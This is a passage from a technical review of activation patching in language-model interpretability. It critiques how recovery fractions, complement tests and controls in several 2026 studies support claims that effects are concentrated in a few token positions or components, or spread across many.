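| Markers, names and descriptions | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At layer 12, the names carry nearly the whole effect. Restoring the markers at that layer does almost nothing, because they pick up the corrupted names again in the next few layers. By layer 20, the markers carry the effect and restoring the names hardly helps. A researcher who tested only layer 20 could correctly report that the effect was concentrated in the markers, but would be wrong to conclude that it started in them.

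At layer 16, patching the markers recovers 0.90 and patching the names recovers 0.56. These add up to 1.46, although patching everything together recovers only 1.00. They overlap because most of the information has already reached the markers, but later layers can still read it from the names. So a complement test can find redundancy simply because the information is partway through a transfer between positions at the layer tested.

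On another 160 questions, with different sets of options, the shift to the markers happened slightly later, with recovery fractions of 0.70 at layer 16 and 0.88 at layer 17. The high recovery at the markers in the last layers is partly due to the model computing its scores there. The timing of the change is more informative. Khan and colleagues had predicted that information about the names would reach the markers in the first third of the network, but this happened around the middle. The evidence comes from one type of model and synthetic questions, so the exact layers won't carry over to other models.

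Blocking the markers' attention to the names in layers 14 to 17 confirmed the route, reducing how often the model followed a misplaced name from 66.9 to 16.2 percent. Blocking layer 16 alone reduced the rate by 41.2 points, most of the 50.7-point total, although Khan and colleagues describe the reading as redundant across layers because no single-layer block had the same effect as blocking all four.

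The source of information is harder to identify when the model supplies it from its weights. For example, "Paris" doesn't appear in the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". A restored state at the end of "Eiffel Tower" might already contain the city, or only the landmark, which a later layer uses to look up the city. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching for tracing such routes. This method sends a clean state to one chosen later component while all other components receive the corrupted one. It can show whether component A affects the answer through component B or affects it directly while B merely strengthens the signal, two cases in which ordinary patching gives the same result.

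### States that no prompt produces

Patching the top five positions gives the model clean states at those positions and leaves corrupted states at the other 95. Each state comes from a real run, but there may be no prompt that produces this mixture. The model's response then shows what it can do with the mixture, which may differ from how it normally reaches its answer.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how combining parts of two natural states can produce an unnatural one. In their example, the natural states fill a circle of radius 1, which includes (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle. They also found that three common ways of altering a model's states moved those states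 away from their natural distribution. They call such a shift harmless if later layers ignore it, and pernicious if it activates a route that the model doesn't normally use. Whether a shift is harmless can depend on the claim being tested. An unusual route is no problem for the claim that a state *can* change the answer to "Paris", but it undermines the claim that the model normally uses that state to produce "Paris".

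*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) constructs a small network in which a patch can change the output without replacing the number the network normally uses. For an input x, the network's internal state is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero. The inputs 1 and 5 give the states (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching the first run with the second along only the direction (1, 1, 0) raises the sum of the first two numbers to 5 and leaves their difference at 1, so the state becomes (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced the third number with 5.

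A similar effect appears in GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task. Patching along a single direction in the layer 8 MLP, selected to change the model's choice of name, lowered the logit difference by 46.7 percent, but patching the entire MLP state raised it by 8 percent. Removing the part of the direction that couldn't affect the MLP's output cut the reduction from 46.7 to 13.5 percent. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, with its reduction falling only from 140.7 to 127.5 percent.

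### The dispute over the patching illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. They argue that such results are facts about how networks represent information. They also claim that the check rejects directions that Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine. In the small network, the genuine direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this shorter vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

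However, the output falls only because the vector is shorter. Rescaling it to length 1 removes the discrepancy, whereas Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to increase it. The patched state becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. The supposedly illusory direction (1, 1, 0) also passes the check after rescaling, because removing the ignored part leaves it pointing the same way as the first vector. The small network therefore can't show whether the check distinguishes genuine directions from illusory ones.

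Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 result is more persuasive. Patching along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that several components often share a task, so a component that consistently shifts the logits by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer. The two groups disagree more fundamentally about whether an explanation of how the model works should include a route that the model doesn't use on ordinary prompts.

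Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often such routes matter. They added hidden pathways to four language models and made sure these stayed inactive on all the test prompts. They then searched the altered models for effective directions on a pronoun task. When the hidden pathways produced unusual activity in individual units, 81 to 100 percent of the successes depended mainly on those pathways. The distance between a patched state and natural ones didn't help identify these cases, and on the pronoun task it did worse than guessing.

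Another proposed check limits each later neuron to the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the effect disappears. In unaltered GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on unusual neuron activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 percent for one search on a grammar task, but that search excluded the directions the model was known to use. The check is unreliable when each neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual, so the low figures don't rule out hidden routes of that kind.

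This problem is less serious for the test of token positions, because the patch replaces the whole state at each position instead of searching for a direction within it. Makelov and colleagues also consider residual stream patches less prone to the illusion. But something similar can happen between positions. Suppose the clean state at position 12 raises the logit difference by 2 points and the one at position 37 lowers it by 2. In ordinary runs the two states always change together, so their effects cancel. Patching position 12 alone still recovers 0.40 of the invented example's 5-point gap.

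### Finding a location and editing it

A patch changes a state in one run, whereas an edit to the weights affects every later prompt. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which MLP layers to edit when changing a fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues found that tracing results did not predict where editing works, and that edits can succeed even in layers where tracing suggests the fact is not stored.

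To explain this, Makelov and colleagues show that this type of edit is approximately equivalent to patching along a single direction. They argue that it can open a previously unused route through almost any MLP layer that lies between the parts of the model that communicate the fact. If so, a successful edit doesn't confirm that the fact was stored in the edited layer. The edit may also fail to change related facts that should follow from the new one.

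Khan and colleagues found that a location can be useful for controlling behaviour. When they blocked attention from the markers to the names in layers 14 to 17, the model followed misplaced names in 14.5 percent of the 951 questions, down from 58.8 percent. Accuracy with the original names hardly changed. But when the options had no descriptions, the same intervention reduced accuracy from 83.8 to 61.5 percent, because the model then needed the names.

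They also trained a version of the model to follow the descriptions and copied some of its layers into the version that followed the names. On 160 questions, copying layers 0 to 13 reduced how often the model followed misplaced names from 75.0 to 35.0 percent, and copying layers 14 to 27 reduced it to 35.6 percent. The first half therefore worked about as well as the second, although information from the names reaches the markers mainly in the second half. In another pair of models, the second half worked better. These results show that editing can be effective away from the location that patching identifies. They don't show where training made the important change, because the two halves had been trained together.

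The names also still influenced the model trained to follow descriptions, although training had made the descriptions outweigh them. The model followed misplaced names in only 11.2 percent of the 320 questions in this test, but this rose to 55.9 percent when Khan and colleagues blocked attention from the markers to the descriptions in layers 14 to 17.

### Averages that hide different kinds of prompt

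The five positions can have an average R of 0.60 without recovering about 0.60 on a typical prompt. R might be 1.00 on 60 percent of prompts and 0 on the rest, or 1.00 on 70 percent and −0.33 on the other 30 percent, where the patch pushes the answer the wrong way. In either case, a claim about how the model handles the task would be wrong for a large minority of prompts.

Averaging over prompts can also put a result in the wrong cell of the table above. Suppose the five positions are both sufficient and necessary on half of the prompts and irrelevant on the other half. Restoring them recovers 0.5 on average and removing them destroys 0.5, which looks like partial reliance on every prompt. The complement test has the same weakness. If the two groups of positions overlap by 0.55 on half of the prompts, and their combined effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects by 0.55 on the other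 half, their average scores add up to 0.90 and the groups appear independent.

A model's behaviour can vary greatly within a single task. Khan and colleagues' further-trained model followed misplaced names in 58.8 percent of questions overall, but in 41.9 percent when the options were departments and 93.7 percent when they were sentiments. A researcher can look for such differences by plotting the result of restoring the positions against the result of removing them, with one point for each prompt. If the points form separate clusters, the researcher can then look for a property of the prompts that predicts the cluster and test that prediction on held-out prompts.

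## Published tests of concentrated and spread-out effects

Few published experiments include every step of the test, but several from 2026 include enough to show where the difficulties are. Three found a large effect in a small share of positions or at a single location. In a fourth, changing one position had no effect, but changing many at once succeeded. In a fifth, a small set of components recovered little of the effect, but the margin of error was very wide.

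### Fifty of 200 input tokens

The most complete of these tests replaces tokens in the prompt rather than internal states. Li and colleagues, who searched for attention heads in Pythia-410M, also searched for the input positions through which the counts of the symbols B and C affect the model's preference between two answer words. The low-count prompt has 50 B's and 150 C's, and the high-count prompt has 150 B's and 50 C's.

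The search replaced symbols in both prompts with a neutral A, one position at a time. At each step, it chose the position that most reduced the difference between the model's preferences on the two prompts. It stopped at 50 positions, after comparing 8,775 candidate sets. Li and colleagues then copied the tokens at those 50 positions from the high-count prompt into the low-count prompt, and did the same with random sets of 50. The table shows the share of the original difference that copying recovered, and the share that remained when A's replaced the 50 symbols instead:

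| Order of the symbols | Chosen 50, recovered | Random 50, recovered | Chosen 50, remaining | Random 50, remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All B's first | 0.871 | 0.251 | 0.148 | 0.755 |
| All C's first | 0.898 | 0.262 | 0.085 | 0.742 |
| Alternating | 0.855 | 0.255 | 0.160 | 0.751 |
| Shuffled | 0.812 | 0.248 | 0.205 | 0.748 |

Copying all 200 symbols would turn the low-count prompt into the high-count one, so the maximum recovered share is exactly 1. The last two columns are a complement test, because once A's fill the 50 positions, the two prompts can differ only in the other 150. In every row, the recovered and remaining shares for the same kind of set sum to within 0.02 of 1. The chosen positions and the rest therefore seem to contribute almost independently, with little redundancy. The random sets recover about 50 / 200 = 0.25, as we would expect if effects are additive.

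In three of the four orderings, however, copying half of the positions can't have any effect. If all the B's come first, the low-count prompt has B's up to position 50 and the high-count prompt has them up to position 150, so the two prompts differ only in the 100 positions in between. They also differ in 100 positions when the C's come first or the symbols alternate. A random set of 50 positions includes about 25 of these 100, but the search can choose all 50 from them.

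If those 100 positions had equal effects, any 50 of them would recover 0.50. If their effects followed an exponential distribution, the best 50 would recover 0.84, close to the measured 0.855 to 0.898. The comparison with 0.25 therefore makes the effect look more concentrated than it is. The effects are clearly unequal, but they could decline smoothly from large to small.

The shuffled ordering gives stronger evidence. Any of the 200 positions can differ between two shuffled prompts, so the random sets are a fair comparison. If the effects of the 200 positions followed an exponential distribution, the best 50 would have a share of 0.59, well below the measured 0.812. The shuffled ordering is also the only one in which the evaluation batch contained new prompts.

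A fixed quarter of the positions carries about four-fifths of the effect on new shuffled prompts. This is good evidence of concentration, although 50 positions is more than a few. It shows only which input tokens matter, not where the model stores or combines the information. Li and colleagues found that removing their selected attention heads' outputs at the final position reduced the effect by 66 to 92 percent, while removing them at the symbol positions reduced it by at most 6 percent. They had chosen those heads for their effect at the final position, so other heads could still be important at earlier positions.

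### Twelve of 53 filler positions

Some models answer more accurately when meaningless text, such as a row of dots, separates the question from the answer. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tests what the model computes at those positions. In one task, the model must add two elements' atomic numbers without writing out any steps. Fifty dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on this task from 21.1 to 24.1 percent.

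They copied the keys and values at the filler positions from a donor prompt into a target prompt, in every layer of a compressed version of the model. For example, the answer to the target prompt might be tungsten plus carbon (74 + 6 = 80), and the answer to the donor prompt gold plus carbon (79 + 6 = 85). If the filler positions carry the first number, copying their keys and values from the donor should make 85 more likely. They measured how many places the donor's answer rose in the model's ranking of possible next tokens.

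Brauer and colleagues chose positions using the logit lens, not by measuring causal effect. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to a state from an earlier layer to see which token scores highest. A position qualified for the first number if, in at least one layer, that number was the top numeric token in more than 15 percent of correctly answered examples. Twelve of the 53 filler positions qualified for the first number and 16 for the second, and a position could qualify for both.

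The results come from 405 pairs of prompts that differ in the first number and 436 that differ in the second. The model answered both prompts in each pair correctly when left alone. The ranges are 95 percent intervals:

| Filler positions copied | First number: places gained | First number: donor's answer given | Second number: places gained | Second number: donor's answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
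| All 53 | 70 (61–85) | 7.4% | 58 (44–73) | 2.8% |
| Chosen 12 or 16 | 65 (54–76) | 4.4% | 49 (38–63) | 1.1% |
| Remaining 41 or 37 | 12 (9–16) | 0.0% | 12 (9–16) | 0.2% |

The chosen positions recover 93 percent of the full filler patch's gain for the first number and 85 percent for the second. The study has no random-position control, but the complement test, which patches only the other filler positions, is more informative here. For the first number, the 12 chosen positions gain an average of about 5.4 places each, compared with 0.3 for each of the other 41. The two groups' gains add up to 77 places, only slightly more than the 70 from patching all the positions together, so their effects overlap little.

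However, the degree of concentration depends on how the outcome is measured. Counting places treats a rise from rank 88 to rank 78 the same as a rise from rank 11 to rank 1, though only the second would change the model's answer. If we compare the logarithms of the ranks instead, the shares fall to about 85 percent for the first number and 76 percent for the second. If we count only the pairs in which the model gave the donor's answer, the shares are about 60 and 40 percent, but the second is roughly five pairs out of 12, too few for a reliable estimate.

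Even the full patch, which copies every filler position, made the model give the donor's answer in only 7.4 percent of pairs for the first number. This isn't surprising, because the question still names the original elements and the final position can read it directly. So although a few filler positions carry most of the filler's influence, the results don't show that they carry most of the influence on the answer.

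Choosing positions by their content reduces the risk of selection bias, because chance variation in the copying results didn't affect the choice. Some risk remains because Brauer and colleagues also tried thresholds of 20 and 30 percent, found weaker localisation, and reported the results for 15 percent. They don't report using separate examples to choose the positions and to score them. But the choice among three thresholds seems unlikely to have produced such a large contrast between 12 positions and the other 41.

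The effect is also localised, at least for this prompt format, because the same numbered positions carry it in every pair. But the exact positions may be fragile. When Brauer and colleagues repeated the logit lens analysis on a higher-precision version of the model, the place where the second number was easiest to read shifted by up to four positions.

A useful further control would track the rank of a number that is the answer to neither prompt. If such numbers rose almost as far in the ranking as the donor's answer, some of the gain would come from general disruption, because copying states can disrupt a calculation without transferring a new value. In a separate task with systems of equations, copying all the filler positions changed the answer in 34.7 percent of pairs but produced the donor's answer in only 6.4 percent.

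### One early location in a written solution

Most patching experiments keep the patched state at the same position. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) move it to a different position in another run. The model writes out its reasoning step by step in the donor run, but must answer the same question immediately in the target run. They insert the residual stream from one token of the written reasoning at the final position of the target prompt, in the same layer.

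One study tested LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,319 arithmetic word problems. LLaMA solved 84.6 percent of them with written reasoning and 8.7 percent without it. For 99.5 percent of the problems, at least one patch led LLaMA to the right answer, even though many of the remaining written solutions were wrong.

That figure is the best result from a large number of attempts. Mehrafarin and colleagues tried every token in about half of the layers, so a 100-token solution allows about 1,600 patches. Average success rates for individual layers ranged from 18 to 33 percent. If each attempt had an independent 20 percent chance of success, 21 attempts would give a 99 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts on the same problem are not independent, but the calculation shows why one successful patch among so many attempts is weak evidence of concentration.

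A second analysis divides each written solution into quarters and searches each quarter for the location, meaning a combination of relative position and layer, that solves the most problems. When the model had room for a longer response, the best location in the first quarter solved 71 percent of the problems under one length limit and 80 percent under another. No location in a later quarter solved more than 24 percent.

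Mehrafarin and colleagues measured the 71 and 80 percent coverage on the same problems they used in the search. At each step, the search adds the location that solves the most problems not yet solved, and the reported coverage is the running total. They don't report results on a held-out set, so both figures are probably slightly too high.

Selection bias alone can't explain the difference between the quarters. If 1,000 locations each had a true success rate of 24 percent, with independent errors across 1,319 problems, the best would appear to solve about 28 percent. Held-out scoring would therefore be unlikely to reverse the result. The bias could be more serious after the search has added dozens of locations, because each addition is another chance to solve the remaining problems by luck.

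The average success rates differ much less, at 33.6 percent for the first quarter and 22.0 percent for the last, so early states are only moderately more useful on average. However, the useful early states occur at the same relative location in many solutions. This may be because written solutions tend to begin similarly and then diverge. Later, the same relative position can hold an operator in one problem and a name in another.

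It is less clear what the early states contain. In one problem, three cats each eat 60 grams of food twice a day, and the question is how long 720 grams will last. The written solution left out the multiplication by three and gave six days. Mehrafarin and colleagues took the layer 15 state at the word "need" in that solution and inserted it into the direct-answer run. The model then wrote a new solution that included all three cats and gave the correct answer, two days.

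The inserted state may have contained part of the solution, or it may mainly have prompted the model to reason in writing despite the instruction not to. Several results favour the second explanation. Patches succeeded 62.5 percent of the time when the model wrote out a full solution, and 10.8 percent when it gave only an answer. When the model was limited to fewer than 25 tokens, the early location lost its advantage. Patching states from the last quarter then solved the most problems, but only after the search had combined at least 50 locations.

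The paper's control does not distinguish between these explanations. On 100 problems, Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the states behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length, and 20.7 percent still led to the right answer. The direction of the original state clearly matters, but this could be because it triggers reasoning. A better control would insert the early state from a different problem's solution. If that worked equally well, the state would carry a general way of answering rather than the solution to the particular problem.

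The experiment shows that one early donor location is often enough to trigger a correct answer. It doesn't measure what share of the effect of written reasoning is concentrated there, because it has no full patch or complement test. All the states go into the same final position, so there is no obvious way to insert the whole written solution at once.

### One position fails and many succeed

Changing a single position may not change the output because the effect is spread out, because other positions hold the same information, or because the researcher chose the wrong position. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) studied prompts that teach the model a task through five worked examples. The task might be to turn "cat" into "CAT", or to repeat the word. They averaged the internal states from ten prompts for one task, inserted the averages into prompts for another,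 and counted how often the model performed the first task.

In Llama-3.2-3B, inserting the averaged state at either the last token of the final example or the first token of the new question did not transfer the task in any of the 28 layers. Yet a simple classifier identified the task from the state at the final example with 100 percent accuracy. At the new question, its accuracy was 63 to 83 percent in the three layers reported.

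They then replaced several positions together at layer 8. With uppercase as the donor task and word repetition as the target task, the results over 50 tests were:

| Positions replaced | Transfer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens in the five examples | 96% | 87–99% |
| All output tokens in the examples | 94% | 84–98% |
| All input tokens in the examples | 0% | 0–7% |

Replacing only the last example's tokens also gave 0 percent, so in this pair of tasks the output tokens are enough as a group to transfer the task, but the last example isn't enough by itself. Removing the state at the last example token did no harm, so the model didn't depend on that position. But adding noise at the first token of the new question in the first half of the network lowered accuracy by 53 to 100 percent, so that position is necessary on these prompts, even though replacing it alone doesn't transfer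 the task.

These results don't generalise to all pairs of tasks. Across 56 pairs, replacing all the output tokens transferred the task only 16.7 percent of the time on average. Seven pairs reached at least 50 percent, while 40 stayed below 10 percent. We can learn little from a failed single-position patch on those 40 pairs, because replacing all the output tokens mostly fails too. The seven successful pairs are more informative. If single-position patches failed in all 70 tests, ten per pair, we could put their true transfer rate below about 4 percent.

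Even for those pairs, counting only completed transfers can miss smaller effects. Suppose replacing each of 15 output positions shifts the logit difference by 0.2 points toward the donor task's answer, and the target task's answer starts 2.5 points ahead. Replacing ten positions closes 2.0 points of that gap, but the answer changes only once at least 13 have been replaced. Cheng and Zhang report a similar pattern. Replacing one to three output positions gave no transfers, replacing ten gave 10 percent, and replacing all of them gave an average of 90 percent.

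This pattern supports the idea that several positions contribute, but it doesn't show how evenly. The right combination of a few positions might be enough. Recording the logit difference for each position would reveal small individual effects, and ranking the positions by their joint effect would show whether a well-chosen ten could do better than 10 percent. Testing the last token of each of the other four examples would also help, since the layer sweep covered only two positions.

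Transfer depends on the content of the inserted states. In the uppercase and repetition pair, replacing the donor states with states from a random source or with noise reduced transfer from 95 to 0 percent in 20 tests. When the states were shuffled among positions, transfer was 0 percent according to the paper's text but 55 percent according to its table of controls. If the table is right, many of the states still work in the wrong positions, which would fit a task signal repeated across the outputs.

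The experiment gives good evidence that neither of two plausible positions is enough on its own to transfer a task between a few compatible pairs. It does not justify the paper's broader claim that replacing any single position fails, or that tasks are generally spread across the examples.

### A wide interval around a small recovery

A low recovery fraction can be mistaken for evidence of a spread-out effect when the measurement is too noisy to tell. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) trained a small transformer (25.7 million parameters) on artificial systems of variables. In the test systems, raising one variable, X, raises another, Y, but a hidden third variable makes X and Y appear negatively related in ordinary observations. The model must predict what happens to Y when someone sets X to a chosen value.

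Each prompt contains four records. Some are ordinary observations, and others report what happened when someone set X directly. Xun trained separate models on different mixtures of records and tested them on 50 systems:

| Records in the prompt | Correct direction | No clear direction | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Half observations, half interventions | 18 | 13 | 19 |
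| Interventions only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

Xun then changed the prompts given to the model trained on mixed records. The model gave the correct direction in seven of nine systems when the observations were erased, but in only four of eight when they were kept and the number of intervention records was doubled from two to four. Conflicting observations seem to prevent the model from using what it has learned about interventions, though both tests are very small.

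The patching result that might suggest a spread-out effect is about network components, not token positions. Eight selected components recovered 0.20 of the effect on held-out data, with a sample of only eight or nine. The interval ran from −0.43 to 0.67, so the components could carry two-thirds of the effect, carry none of it, or work against it. The result is therefore compatible with both a concentrated effect and a widely spread one.

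If the interval covers about two standard errors on each side, individual recovery fractions had a standard deviation of roughly 0.8. Reducing the margin to 0.10 on each side would take around 250 independent cases. Even a precise result of 0.20 would not be enough to show that the effect is spread out, because the selection might have missed the important components. The researcher would also need to show that a much larger set recovers most of the effect and that carefully chosen small sets do not.

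Xun claims that patching locates the switch between the two kinds of evidence in the middle layers, at the positions of the observations. It doesn't conclude that the effect is spread out. Eight particular components failed to recover the whole effect, but that doesn't contradict the claim, which is about a region of the prompt. Those components could be the wrong eight, or many components in that region could each contribute a little.

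### One sample or sixty-four

Xun also estimates how often random variation in the records would lead even a model that used them perfectly to predict the wrong direction. With a single set of records, this would happen in 26 percent of systems. Averaging the predictions from eight sets lowers the figure to 9 percent. An experiment with a single sample can therefore produce a seemingly clear result that disappears with more data.

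Suppose a researcher restores 100 positions one at a time, using a single evaluation sample, and one position recovers 100 percent of the effect. The researcher then repeats the experiment with 64 samples, and no position recovers a measurable share. Would this second hypothetical result show that the effect is spread out?

The first result is weak evidence regardless of the second. If the outcome is whether the model answers correctly, a single sample can only score 0 or 100 percent. If each patch had an independent 5 percent chance of changing a close decision to the right answer, at least one of the 100 positions would recover 100 percent in more than 99 percent of such experiments.

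The second result could mean several things, and the clean–corrupted gap is the first place to look. The gap may be large in individual samples but change sign between them, so that it almost disappears on average. The recovery fraction is then unstable. Three possible results with 64 samples illustrate the difference, with the margins showing 95 percent intervals:

| Average clean–corrupted gap | Recovery from the full patch | What the single-position failures suggest |
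|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ± 0.25 | Unstable | The gap is too small to measure |
| 5.0 ± 0.2 | 0.90 | No single fixed position carries the effect |
| 5.0 ± 0.2 | 0.02 | The effect isn't in the patched states at this layer |

In the first case, the researcher needs prompts with a larger and more consistent gap. Only the second case offers evidence that the effect is spread across positions, though the effect might instead depend on two positions together or move between positions from sample to sample. In the third case, testing more combinations of the same positions is unlikely to help.

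The researcher can tell these apart by plotting the recovery curve for larger sets and looking at each sample separately. The average over 64 samples can't distinguish them by itself.

### How the published tests compare

The strength of a study's controls matters more than the size of its headline recovery figure. Li and colleagues' test on shuffled sequences is the only one here that combines new prompts, random positions, a known ceiling and a form of complement test. Brauer and colleagues did not test random sets, but their complement test makes it unlikely that an arbitrary set of 12 filler positions would have done as well. The last three columns concern token positions, so they do not apply to Xun's test of eight components.

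| Study | Split between choosing and scoring | Control | Full-patch ceiling | Complement test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | New prompts in one of four orderings | Random sets of 50 positions recover about 0.25 | Exactly 1, because copying every symbol reproduces the donor prompt | Masking the chosen 50 leaves 0.09–0.21 of the effect |
| Brauer and colleagues | None reported, but positions chosen by content rather than effect | No random positions | Donor's answer gains 70 or 58 places | Remaining positions gain 12 places |
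| Mehrafarin and colleagues | None; the search and score use the same problems | Random vectors preserve 20.7% of successes | None | None |
| Cheng and Zhang | Positions chosen by role, not by a ranking | Random states and noise give no transfer | 96% in one pair of tasks | Input tokens alone give no transfer |
| Xun, eight components | Held-out data, with a sample of eight or nine | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
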